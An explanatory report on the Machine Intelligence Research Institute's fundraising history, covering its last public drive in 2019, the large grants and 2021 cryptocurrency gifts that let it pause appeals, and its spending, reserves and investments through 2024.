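# Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped public fundraising after 2019 and why it started again

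## What MIRI is and how it raised money before the pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its leaders argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Almost all of MIRI's funding comes from donations. In the late 2010s, it ran a public campaign with a target and a deadline at the end of each year. After the December 2019 campaign, it did not run another for six years.

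Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. The purpose stated on its early tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Within a few years Yudkowsky, its best-known figure, had come to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality, and the institute's work shifted to that danger. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. It then sold the conference and its old name, became MIRI in early 2013 and turned mostly to research.

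MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. This simplifies a little, given the conferences, but it fits the years before the pause well enough. The research was on alignment, which means making very capable AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and much of it was mathematics. The best-known publication of 2018, "Embedded Agency" by the MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, starts from the observation that nobody has a good theory of how an agent should reason and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about. A newer line of work involved building software, and MIRI kept most of that private under a policy, announced in 2018, of not publishing research by default. It also ran all-expenses-paid workshops for programmers and computer scientists, eight of them in 2018, partly to find people to hire.

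By the end of 2019, MIRI had about 30 staff, roughly two thirds of them researchers. Its growth was recent, with expenses rising from $645,000 in 2010 to $2.1 million in 2017 and $6.05 million in 2019, according to the Form 990s (the yearly public tax returns of US nonprofits) collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

### Five terms

The story of the pause turns on a few words from nonprofit finance.

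- Reserves are the money and investments that a nonprofit holds and can spend on future work. MIRI (2024) put its own at $16 million for the end of 2024.
- Runway is how long the reserves would last at the expected rate of spending if nothing more came in. MIRI expected its $16 million to last just over two years, which implies spending of a little under $8 million a year.
- A formal fundraiser is a dated public campaign with a stated target, such as MIRI's drive for $1 million between 2 and 31 December 2019. A standing donation page is not one, and neither is a private request to a rich supporter, so a nonprofit can go years without a fundraiser and still take in millions.
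- A time-restricted gift is one that the recipient may spend only from certain dates, or only up to a certain sum a year. Someone who gives $10 million on condition that no more than $2 million goes out each year adds $10 million to the balance sheet and $2 million to this year's budget.
- A matching grant is money that a funder pays only in proportion to what other donors give. For the fundraiser of December 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking process that the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn largely funds, offered one dollar for each dollar up to $1.6 million. Donors gave $1,802,437, as MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records, so MIRI collected the whole match and the last $202,437 of donations brought in nothing extra.

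### How a year-end drive worked

MIRI had run matched fundraising campaigns since its early years. In the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. By 2017, MIRI held an annual campaign that ended on 31 December, the last day for US taxpayers to make a gift they can deduct from that year's income. Outside sponsors usually offered to match some of the donations.

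MIRI set its 2018 fundraising targets by a rule of thumb, which was to raise enough each year to pay for the next (MIRI, 2018). It expected ordinary spending in 2019 to fall between $4.4 million and $5.5 million, with $4.8 million as its best guess, and had raised about $4.3 million by 25 November 2018. The main target of $500,000 would bring the total to $4.8 million, and the "accelerated growth" target of $1.2 million would bring it to the top of the range.

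Almost all the uncertainty in that range came from the number of researchers MIRI would manage to hire. In 2017 it had set out to add ten in two years, and it had added two so far. So the targets were in effect the cost of hiring, and had little to do with keeping MIRI running, since it already held about a year and a half of reserves.

In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI raised far more than it had asked for, and the surplus led it to spend more the next year. It had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million, according to its *2018 in Review* (2019). The extra money went to workshops, better-paid internships, raises for staff who had been paid well below market rates, and about $300,000 to secure and fit out a larger office. Some of those costs were one-off, but the higher salaries carried over into the budget MIRI used to set its next target.

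The five-week campaign raised $951,817 from 348 donors, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), nearly double the main target. About 37% of that was matching money, or some $350,000, which leaves roughly $600,000 from the donors themselves. The matching came through four channels, each with its own terms:

- Professional poker players ran a "Double Up Drive" that matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI.
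- Employers matched over $62,000 that their staff had given.
- Facebook and PayPal put up $7 million for all US charities on Giving Tuesday, the charity day after Thanksgiving, with limits of $2,500 per donation and $20,000 per donor. The pool ran dry in the sixteenth second. Eleven MIRI supporters had got in 20 donations worth $40,072 by then.
- WeTrust, a cryptocurrency project, split a small pool by a formula that gave heavy weight to the number of separate donors. MIRI won over 91% of the pool, though the whole exercise, donations included, brought it only a little more than $31,000.

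The 2018 drive had no very large gift. The year before, MIRI had raised $2,504,625, more than two and a half times as much, from 358 donors, only ten more than in 2018. Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 of that in a single donation of Ethereum, the cryptocurrency he co-invented, near the end of the campaign, when cryptocurrency prices were very high. A few hundred people gave each year, and the total depended on whether one or two of them were rich enough that December to make a very large gift.

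### The last drive, December 2019

MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million, again to support growth. The research team had gained eight people in two years, and a ninth, starting in February 2020, would bring it to 20. MIRI expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Its budget for 2020 was $6.8 million, up from about $6 million in 2019. It had forecast $4.8 million for 2019.

MIRI calculated its 2019 target differently from its 2018 one. It chose $1 million because that would give it reserves of 1.25 to 1.5 years of spending going into 2020. Under its old rule of raising each year's budget the year before, the drive would have needed to raise close to $2.9 million, more than even the 2017 drive had raised. That is the difference between the $6.8 million budget and the roughly $3.9 million in 2019 contributions outside the drive, based on MIRI's tax return. MIRI spent $6.05 million in 2019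 and took in $4.76 million.

The drive fell well short of its goal, raising $601,120 from at least 259 donors, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, which counts all anonymous donors as one. About a fifth of the total came in during one minute on 3 December, when Facebook again offered to match donations and its $7 million pool ran out in 14 seconds. No donor gave more than $100,000, and only two gave more than $50,000.

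MIRI offered eight possible reasons and said it did not know how much weight each deserved. Ethereum was worth much less than in 2017, and some holders had said they were waiting for a better price. The US had changed its tax rules on deductions in 2018. Some people who had been earning money to donate had switched to working directly on the problems they cared about. MIRI's non-disclosure policy may have put off donors who disagreed with it or who had too little published research to judge MIRI by. Some donors may have thought that a bigger MIRI had less use for each extra dollar. MIRI had also encouraged supporters in earlier years to give sooner, which may have pulled donations forward into 2017 and 2018. It had one matching opportunity of the kind that brings in new money, down from three the year before. Chance may also have played a part, since one to four large donors tended to determine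 the size of each year's total.

Ethereum's low price helps to explain the fall from 2017 to 2018, but not the further fall of about $351,000 in 2019, because cryptocurrency holders had supplied only about 6% of the 2018 drive. The tax change does little to explain the later fall either, since it was already in force in 2018. The loss of matching money explains much more. Matching supplied some $350,000 in 2018. In 2019 Facebook's match came to $45,915, and employers added an amount that MIRI did not report separately. If employers gave about as much as before, lost matching money accounts for roughly $250,000 of the drop. The most it could account for is about $300,000. Donors' own giving also fell, but by far less than the total drop.

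The secrecy problem is harder to measure and probably mattered more in the long run. Several donors had raised it with MIRI directly. The 2019 appeal quoted Nate Soares, then executive director, as saying that progress that year had been "slower than expected" and that he had been disappointed by how long the groundwork was taking. So MIRI was asking people to fund research they mostly could not read, while telling them it was behind schedule. A large grantmaker can at least ask for a private conversation before deciding, but someone giving a few hundred dollars generally has to take the work on trust.

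Missing the target did little immediate harm. The shortfall of about $400,000 equaled three weeks of the 2020 budget, and MIRI entered the year with 1.2 to 1.4 years of reserves, compared with its goal of 1.25 to 1.5. It said it could go ahead with most of its growth plans.

### How much the drives supplied

By this time, public campaigns provided a modest part of MIRI's income. The table compares each campaign with the total contributions on that year's Form 990. The comparison is imperfect because MIRI processed some December gifts in January and the tax return follows slightly different rules from MIRI's own tallies.

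| Year | Raised in the year-end drive | Donors to the drive | All contributions that year | Drive's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.50 million | 358 | $5.85 million | 43% |
| 2018 | $0.95 million | 348 | $5.52 million | 17% |
| 2019 | $0.60 million | at least 259 | $4.55 million | 13% |

MIRI reported just over $5.1 million in income for 2018. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving, gave $1.4 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund within the effective altruism movement, gave $529,000. Together the two institutions supplied about 38% of the year's income. An anonymous Ethereum investor in Canada gave another $1.02 million, or 20%. The drive, including matching funds, brought in less than a fifth of the income, although 348 of the year's 637 donors gave to it.

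Institutions probably mattered even more in 2019. Open Philanthropy was in the last year of a three-year grant of $3.75 million, paid at $1.25 million a year, and it added a new grant of $2,652,500 over two years. If it paid half of the new grant in 2019, MIRI received about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy, or 57% of its contributions for the year. The timing of the payments is an assumption, but even a much lower figure would be far more than the December drive raised.

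MIRI's funding was concentrated before these three years too. Its *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 distinct donors since 2000 and names ten who have each given at least $500,000. The ten include Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, Thiel's foundation and several people who made their money in cryptocurrency.

Four months after the disappointing drive, MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750, almost thirteen times what the drive had raised.

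## The 2020 grant and the cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 in February 2020, and MIRI announced the grant on 27 April. MIRI was also due to receive $1.06 million that year from Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant. Together, the grants provided $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, which MIRI (2020) estimated at roughly 60% of its expected budgets. MIRI wrote that the new money left it in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow.

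Open Philanthropy increased its 2019 grant to MIRI in November of that year, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. Only $1.06 million of the grant was left for 2020, so MIRI must have received more than half of it in the first year. Open Philanthropy therefore accounted for about 62% of MIRI's 2019 contributions, rather than the 57% that an even split would give.

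### Why Open Philanthropy gave, and whose money it was

The 2020 grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it however it chose. Open Philanthropy published very little about why it gave so much more than before. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives the reasoning, along with serious reservations. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had limited its first grant to $500,000. It doubted that MIRI's approach was worth more than other kinds of safety research, and it found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. It also worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had made few other grants in the field.

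By late 2017 Open Philanthropy had made several more grants, which eased the last worry. A machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had also given a very favorable review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Its technical advisers' views, taken together, still left it skeptical. But it now saw much stronger evidence that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from other people's. So it set out to pay for about half of MIRI's budget, though it thought success unlikely, and by 2020 it was paying for more than half.

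At first, part of the 2020 grant seemed to come from cryptocurrency. MIRI credited $1.46 million of it to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the trading platform BitMEX, who had agreed to contribute to Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing long-term risks. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) expected Delo to start with around $5 million a year. Then Delo faced legal charges, and Open Philanthropy dropped the plan. It later added to the post that it had never received any money from Delo, and that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had paid for all the grants he was supposed to help fund.

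MIRI therefore got the full amount, and none of it came from Delo. The records of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, still reflect the plan. Its entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* is for $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than the total.

### 3,001 MKR

The larger of the two gifts of May 2021 came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had supported MIRI before. The investor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting token of MakerDAO. MakerDAO is a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one US dollar. MKR holders vote on the project's rules, such as what borrowers must put up as collateral. The price of MKR is not fixed and can change a lot within weeks.

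MIRI sold all the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The gift was worth more than Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants from 2016 to 2020, which totaled $14.6 million.

MIRI sold the 3,001 MKR promptly in May 2021, when the price was close to its peak. Both a year later and in May 2025, the price was less than half of what MIRI had sold for. Selling on either date would have brought in at least $7.8 million less, which is about what MIRI spent in all of 2020. MIRI could not have known the price would fall, but it paid its staff in dollars, so keeping most of its savings in a single token would have been a big risk.

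MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each of the four years from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. In its newsletter that month, MIRI described this as "like a multi-year grant". The uneven figure for 2025 suggests that the donor chose the yearly cap first and left the rest of the sale proceeds for the last year.

MIRI did not explain why the donor wanted a schedule. One likely reason is that MIRI lacked a plan. Five months earlier, it had told supporters that its main line of research had mostly failed and that it was looking for another. MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so $15.6 million would have paid for two years or more of whatever it tried next. The cap gave MIRI time to choose a new direction before it received most of the money. The donor may also have wanted other people to keep giving, since $2.5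 million would cover only 33% to 42% of MIRI's expected 2021 spending.

An ordinary multi-year grant would also have spread the money out, but on worse terms for MIRI, because a funder who pays in yearly installments can stop. Delo's promised funding had disappeared that way, and MIRI would have gone without the money if Moskovitz and Tuna had not stepped in. If the donor had promised MKR each year, MIRI would also have carried the risk of a falling price. Instead, it had all the dollars in 2021, could invest what it was not yet allowed to spend, and did not have to satisfy the donor or anyone else before each year's money became available.

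MIRI's audited accounts show the effect of the schedule, as they list money with donor restrictions separately. The table compares those balances with what would have been left of the MKR gift if MIRI had spent its full allowance every year. The balances come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

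| End of year | MKR money left under the schedule | All donor-restricted money in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10,592,829 | $11,580,012 |
| 2023 | $8,092,829 | $9,007,567 |
| 2024 | $5,592,829 | $6,251,692 |
| 2025 | $0 | $195,310 |

The two columns fall by similar amounts and never differ by as much as $1 million. Smaller gifts with their own conditions could account for the difference. So MIRI seems to have used the full $2.5 million each year and the whole remainder in 2025. The restriction also meant that in the early years MIRI had much less available to spend than its total net assets. At the end of 2022 it had net assets of $23.8 million, but nearly half of that had donor restrictions, and most of the restricted money was reserved for later years.

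### 1,050 ETH

Around 12 May 2021, Vitalik Buterin unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 ETH, the coin of the Ethereum network. MIRI valued the gift at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 a coin. MIRI could spend it at any time, so it added more to MIRI's usable money in 2021 than the far larger MKR gift did.

Buterin gave away much larger sums that week. The creators of several joke cryptocurrencies, including Shiba Inu, had sent huge quantities of their tokens to his public wallet as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never sell. By May the tokens were worth billions of dollars on paper, and he began to sell some and give others away. A fund for Covid relief in India received Shiba Inu tokens nominally worth about $1 billion, and the Methuselah Foundation, which works on aging, received about $330 million, also mostly in newer tokens. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their effects,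 received 13,292 ETH, worth about $55 million at the price MIRI used. The Charter Cities Institute received 500 ETH.

MIRI's gift was among the smaller ones, but it was in a coin that was easy to sell. The largest gifts were in newer tokens, which lost much of their value as soon as news of the donations spread, so the reported values of those gifts overstate what the recipients could raise from them. In the days before the donations, some people in the effective altruism movement had tried to reach Buterin to ask him to give. It is unclear whether they influenced him, and MIRI was an unsurprising choice because he had already given it more than $1 million.

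MIRI did not announce when it sold the ETH. It gave a sale price for the MKR but only a valuation for Buterin's coins. It may have sold them within days, as it seems to have done with the MKR, and it had certainly sold most of them by the end of 2022, when its accounts listed $126,637 of cryptocurrency. If MIRI had still held all 1,050 coins, that would value them at $121 each, and ETH traded far above that price throughout 2021 and 2022.

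### The same donors as in 2017

Both donors had also given during the cryptocurrency boom of 2017. That May, the anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ETH, which MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called its largest donation to date. Buterin gave $763,970 in December. Cryptocurrency supplied about 42% of MIRI's contributions that year, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), and these two gifts made up more than 70% of the cryptocurrency total. The rest included $367,575 in Bitcoin from Christian Calderon and $295,899 from the poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley.

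The anonymous investor may have given in 2018 as well. MIRI's list of top contributors dates this person's gifts to 2018 and 2021, although the 2021 announcement and the documents of the time all date the earlier gift to 2017. The list may be off by a year, but an anonymous Ethereum investor in Canada did give MIRI $1.02 million in 2018. The 2017 donor also lived outside the United States, since MIRI counted that gift as international support. If they were the same person, the MKR was that person's third gift of at least $1 million.

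MIRI's cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 came from earlier supporters who had become far richer. Buterin's gift in December 2017 came to about 1,000 ETH, based on a price of roughly $750 at the end of that year. In 2021 he gave 1,050 ETH, worth almost six times as much in dollars. The anonymous investor's 2021 gift was about 15 times as large as the investor's 2017 gift.

MIRI had also received a large cryptocurrency gift in 2013, when a single donation of Ripple from Jed McCaleb made up 33% of its contributions. MIRI (2017) left large one-time donations out of its targets for the 2017 drive because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". MIRI has acknowledged that cryptocurrency donors give heavily in boom years, and it thought the weak market of late 2025 might have reduced their support.

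### The fundraiser MIRI called off in November 2020

MIRI had already skipped a fundraiser before the cryptocurrency arrived. Its *October 2020 newsletter*, published on 23 October, had announced a drive from 29 November to 2 January. MIRI chose dates in two tax years so that donors could give in whichever year suited them. Congress had loosened the rules on deducting donations for 2020, in some cases allowing people to deduct gifts equal to their whole income.

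On 30 November, a day after the drive was due to start, MIRI announced in its *November 2020 newsletter* (2020) that it would not hold a formal fundraiser after all. It still asked supporters to take part in Facebook's matching offer on Giving Tuesday the next morning, and its donation page stayed open.

MIRI explained itself three weeks later in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), giving two reasons. The first was that its research was in transition. Since 2017 it had put most of its hopes into finding new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with today's machine learning. Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Some of the project's staff were leaving. MIRI would wait until its plans were more solid before making its case to donors.

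The second reason was money. MIRI listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy for the year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from all other donors. MIRI (2020) described its funding situation as "good" in a summary on the forum LessWrong.

Those figures add up to about $6.4 million, while MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It called off its 2020 fundraiser even though it was about $1 million short. By the beginning of December 2017, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million, well above the roughly $2.1 million it spent that year, but it ran a fundraiser anyway because it wanted to hire. The comparison is a little weaker because MIRI had more money promised for the following year in 2020 than in 2017. Even so, a good year for donations had not stopped MIRI from fundraising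 in 2017, so the lack of a plan to present to donors probably mattered more than donations in its 2020 decision.

What changed between 23 October and 30 November is harder to establish. MIRI had known about the Open Philanthropy grant since the spring, so the grant was not what changed. Its leaders may have given up on the research in those weeks, or decided that they could not ask for money while they were giving up on it. In December, MIRI announced that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had awarded it another $563,000, nearly as much as the 2019 drive had raised. If it learned of the award in November, a fundraiser would have seemed much less necessary.

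MIRI had called off its drive more than five months before the gifts of May 2021, so they did not start the pause, but they probably explain why it lasted. The Open Philanthropy grant covered only 2020 and 2021, and MIRI had described the cancelled drive as a delay. Without the cryptocurrency, MIRI would have reached the end of 2021 with its largest grant used up and good reason to ask the public again, even without a new plan. With it, MIRI could spend about $11.3 million from the three sources in 2021 alone, against a budget of at most $7.5 million.

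MIRI's later accounts are consistent with this order of events. In December 2024, MIRI said it had not held fundraisers because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and because it had scaled back its alignment research. A year later, it mentioned only the support, leaving out that it had first stopped asking for money while it was unsure what the money was for.

On 6 November 2021, in its first decision after the cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI told newsletter readers that it would not run a formal fundraiser that year either. The wording was almost the same as in 2020, but this time MIRI gave no explanation.

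## Spending and reserves in the years without a fundraiser, 2020 to 2024

MIRI ended 2021 with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $29.6 million, more than four times what it had spent that year. This figure is close to its reserves, because MIRI owned little besides cash and investments. By the end of 2024, net assets had fallen to $15.2 million, still well above the $8.6 million MIRI held at the end of 2019, when its last public fundraiser before the pause closed.

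The table gives figures from MIRI's Form 990s, taken from ProPublica. The last column is net assets divided by that year's expenses.

| Year | Contributions | All revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Years of spending held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.55 million | $4.76 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | 1.2 |
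| 2021 | $25.77 million | $25.56 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $1.60 million | $1.91 million | $5.33 million | $23.76 million | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $1.86 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $1.53 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million | 2.3 |

ProPublica takes its figures from IRS data files. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its Form 990 for 2024, gives the same revenue, expenses and deficit of $4,973,788 for that year, and the same figures for 2023. MIRI's auditors reported the same net assets, to the dollar, for the end of every year from 2021 to 2024.

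The revenue of $25.56 million for 2021 is harder to check directly, but it is consistent with the audited accounts. MIRI began that year with $9.56 million, and the surplus on its tax return, Form 990, would have brought it to $28.31 million. The auditors' total is $1.3 million higher. Unrealized investment gains, which the Form 990 surplus excludes, could explain the difference, since stock markets rose strongly that year.

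MIRI (2024) reported yearly expenses for 2019 to 2023 that ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. The 2022 figure evidently comes from MIRI's audited accounts, which total $5.36 million. The tax return for that year rounds to $5.3 million because Form 990 leaves out donated space, and the audited accounts include $32,530 for office space that MIRI used for free.

### Why a gift from 2021 left a deficit in 2024

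MIRI counts a gift as revenue on receipt, even if the donor has barred it from spending the money for years. It records a time-restricted gift as money with donor restrictions, then reclassifies each part as unrestricted when that part becomes available. This doesn't change total revenue. In 2024, MIRI reclassified $3,066,425. About $2.5 million of that came from the MKR gift of May 2021 and paid for more than a third of the year's costs.

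The 2021 figure therefore includes the whole MKR gift and Buterin's ETH. MIRI's 2024 return has a table of five years of donations, used to test whether a charity has broad public support, which excludes "unusual grants". It lists 2021 contributions of $5,307,865, which is $20.46 million less than the full total. The difference is almost certainly the two cryptocurrency gifts. MIRI had announced them as worth $19.97 million, about $492,000 less than the excluded amount, and it recorded a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets in 2021. It probably recorded the coins at their value on the day they arrived and sold them for slightly less.

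In 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a two-year grant of $7.70 million. MIRI must have recorded the money in installments, because its contributions from all donors that year totaled $7.63 million, less than the grant alone.

The deficits look smaller if the MKR gift is spread over the years in which MIRI could spend it, at $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024.

| Year | Surplus or deficit on the Form 990 | With the MKR gift spread out |
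|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +$18.75 million | +$5.66 million |
| 2022 | –$3.42 million | –$0.92 million |
| 2023 | –$5.02 million | –$2.52 million |
| 2024 | –$4.97 million | –$2.47 million |

About half of the deficit in both 2023 and 2024 therefore came from the accounting, because MIRI was spending the gift on the donor's schedule. The other half was a real draw on money that MIRI could have spent at any time, most of it left over from 2021.

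On the spread-out figures, MIRI spent $25.5 million over the four years and took in $25.3 million. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were roughly the $9.6 million it had held at the end of 2020 plus the $5.6 million of the MKR gift that it could not use until 2025, so its older savings were intact after four years without a fundraiser.

The yearly $2.5 million covered 37% of expenses in 2021, 47% in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2024. The rest had to come from somewhere else. From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million, and the money came from four places:

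- the MKR gift, $7.5 million (40%)
- reserves free of restrictions, $5.9 million (32%)
- new grants and donations, $3.4 million (18%)
- interest, dividends, investment sales and small items such as book sales, $1.9 million (10%)

New giving shrank every year, although the donation page stayed open throughout. Contributions other than grants, the nearest thing in MIRI's audited accounts to a record of ordinary donors, fell from $662,330 in 2022 to $278,992 in 2023 and $173,568 in 2024. The December 2019 drive alone had raised $601,120. The comparison is rough because MIRI made the split between grants and contributions itself, and some individuals give through foundations. The decline is what one would expect from donors who had heard that MIRI was well funded and unsure of its plans.

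### The research push and the cutback

MIRI had less need to raise money both because it had received large gifts and because it had cut back its research program. It says the cutback began in "late 2020 and 2021" and describes 2021 and 2022 as a time of reevaluating its strategy.

In 2017 MIRI began to expand the research it later cut back. Until then it had planned to grow slowly to 13 to 17 researchers and a budget of $3 million to $4 million, and stay there. It decided instead to pursue several lines of research at once and to hire mostly software engineers, who could build and test ideas. MIRI (2017) told applicants that it was generally happy to pay strong candidates "whatever salary they would need to work at MIRI". It also warned supporters that with experiments "most things tried don't work". It expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2019 if the hiring succeeded, but spent $6.05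 million that year and $7.72 million in 2020.

Engineers were expensive. The highest-paid person at MIRI in 2021 was Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work on the language Haskell. He earned $599,902, about 9% of MIRI's spending that year, according to ProPublica. Nate Soares, who ran the organization, earned $129,916.

After MIRI gave up on its main research project at the end of 2020, its expenses fell to $6.81 million in 2021 and $5.33 million in 2022, 31% less than in 2020. Salaries fell from about $4.1 million in 2020 to $3.5 million in 2022, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the decrease. The rest came from other costs, which the move out of Berkeley had pushed up in 2020.

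MIRI's staff stayed close to the 30 or so people it had in late 2019, although some of the research staff left and the planned growth never happened. Its tax returns list 31 employees in 2021 and 32 in 2022, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data. Those figures overstate the size of the staff at any one time because they include everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year. MIRI reported 28 for 2024.

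If MIRI had kept spending at its 2020 rate, it would have spent about $30.9 million from 2021 through 2024, compared with the $25.5 million it did spend. The difference of $5.3 million is a little over a quarter of what the two cryptocurrency gifts brought in. The gifts therefore mattered far more than the cutback, but without the cutback MIRI would have been down to two years of reserves by the end of 2023, about a year sooner than it was.

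The low spending lasted only one year. Audited expenses rose by $1.7 million in 2023, to $7.1 million. Contractor fees nearly doubled, from $734,266 to $1,424,141, and grants to others rose from $10,000 to $318,000. Salaries rose by about $618,000, and more than 60% of that was the increase in Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay from $188,233 to $573,477. As MIRI moved toward public warnings and policy work, its outreach costs rose from $193,521 in 2022 to $948,460 in 2023 and $1,758,514 in 2024. MIRI's total spending in 2023 exceeded its 2021 level, so less ambitious research explains the lack of a fundraiser much better for 2021 and 2022 than for 2023.

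### Where MIRI kept the money

At the end of 2021 MIRI had $17.2 million in cash and about $12 million in investments, which it describes as a broad range of US and foreign stocks and bonds. According to the notes to its 2023 accounts, MIRI puts spare cash into holdings it can sell quickly, "including money market accounts and equity securities".

In 2022 stocks and bonds fell together, so owning both gave little protection. MIRI's investments fell in value by $2.43 million, or about a fifth. Interest and dividends of $292,715 reduced the net loss to $2.14 million, almost five months of that year's spending. If MIRI had put the whole $29 million into the same mix, its value would have fallen by close to $6 million.

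Markets then recovered. MIRI's investments earned $1.56 million in 2023 and $1.42 million in 2024, for a net gain of about $850,000 from 2022 to 2024. In 2024 they brought in more than twice as much as donations did. MIRI attributed its larger-than-expected reserves to good returns that year and to spending less than planned.

The recovery also left MIRI more exposed to investment losses than before. It paid its bills from cash and left its investments mostly alone, so its cash fell while its investments grew.

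| End of year | Cash | Investments | Share in investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $13.7 million | $9.9 million | 42% |
| 2023 | $8.3 million | $11.4 million | 58% |
| 2024 | $2.2 million | $12.6 million | 85% |

At the end of 2024, MIRI had enough cash for about four months of spending, after which it would have had to sell investments or raise money. Another fall in prices like the one in 2022 would have cost it about $2.5 million, and it would have had to sell at the lower prices to pay salaries. An organization with two years of money has much less time to wait for prices to recover than one with four. The usual advice is to move money out of stocks as the date for spending it gets closer, but the share of MIRI's money in stocks grew.

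MIRI's reliance on cryptocurrency donors adds to the risk, because cryptocurrency also crashed in 2022. A year in which MIRI's investments lose money is therefore likely to be a bad year for its biggest supporters too, so MIRI could need more donations when they have less to give.

### How large a reserve is enough

The reserve MIRI considered sufficient grew along with its budget. Before 2017 it set its fundraising targets to keep one year of runway. In 2017 it raised this to a year and a half, saying the organization had grown. Its target for 2019 was between 1.25 and 1.5 years. By 2024 the rule was "at least two years", which MIRI stated without giving a reason.

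The change is much bigger in dollars. One year's runway in late 2017 was about $2.8 million, the budget planned for 2018. Two years' runway at the end of 2024 was almost $16 million. The choice of standard also affects when MIRI needs a fundraiser. In December 2024 MIRI had almost nothing to spare under the two-year standard, but it would have had about $4 million to spare under the 2017 standard of a year and a half.

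A small research organization has good reasons to hold a lot of money. The most obvious is hiring, which mattered to MIRI in 2024 because it was building new teams. Someone who leaves a well-paid engineering job for a nonprofit wants to know that the salary will still be there in two years. Much of MIRI's work also takes longer than a budget year, including the book it was then preparing.

MIRI's income and costs are also hard to predict. In 2017 it expected that, on the money it then had, its growth plan would leave it with about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. Thanks to generous donors, it started that year with about a year and a half. Contributions fell from $5.3 million in 2021, excluding the two cryptocurrency gifts, to $1.6 million in 2022, after the Open Philanthropy grant had ended. Without the cryptocurrency gifts, and with the same spending, MIRI would have run out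 of money around the end of 2023.

It is harder to see how much MIRI saved on fundraising itself. It assigned $158,442 of its costs to fundraising in 2023, a year with no fundraiser, and $22,430 in 2024. Even the larger sum is about 2% of its spending. A drive mainly takes up the time of the few senior people who have to write the appeal and answer donors' questions, and the accounts do not measure that time well.

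However, money in reserve does nothing for the cause until MIRI spends it. A donor who gave in 2021 could instead have paid for another group's work that year. MIRI acknowledged this in 2017, when its reserves were much smaller, writing that its longer runway might make it "a better year than usual" for long-time supporters to back other projects, though it added that it knew of no better use for additional money than MIRI itself.

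The objection is stronger for MIRI than for most charities because of how MIRI sees the risk from AI. It wrote in 2024 that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research, and that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent it. If the danger is that close, work done in 2022 should be worth more than the same work done in 2026. Yet at the end of 2022 MIRI had enough in reserve to cover more than four years of spending, and it had spent less that year than in any year since 2018.

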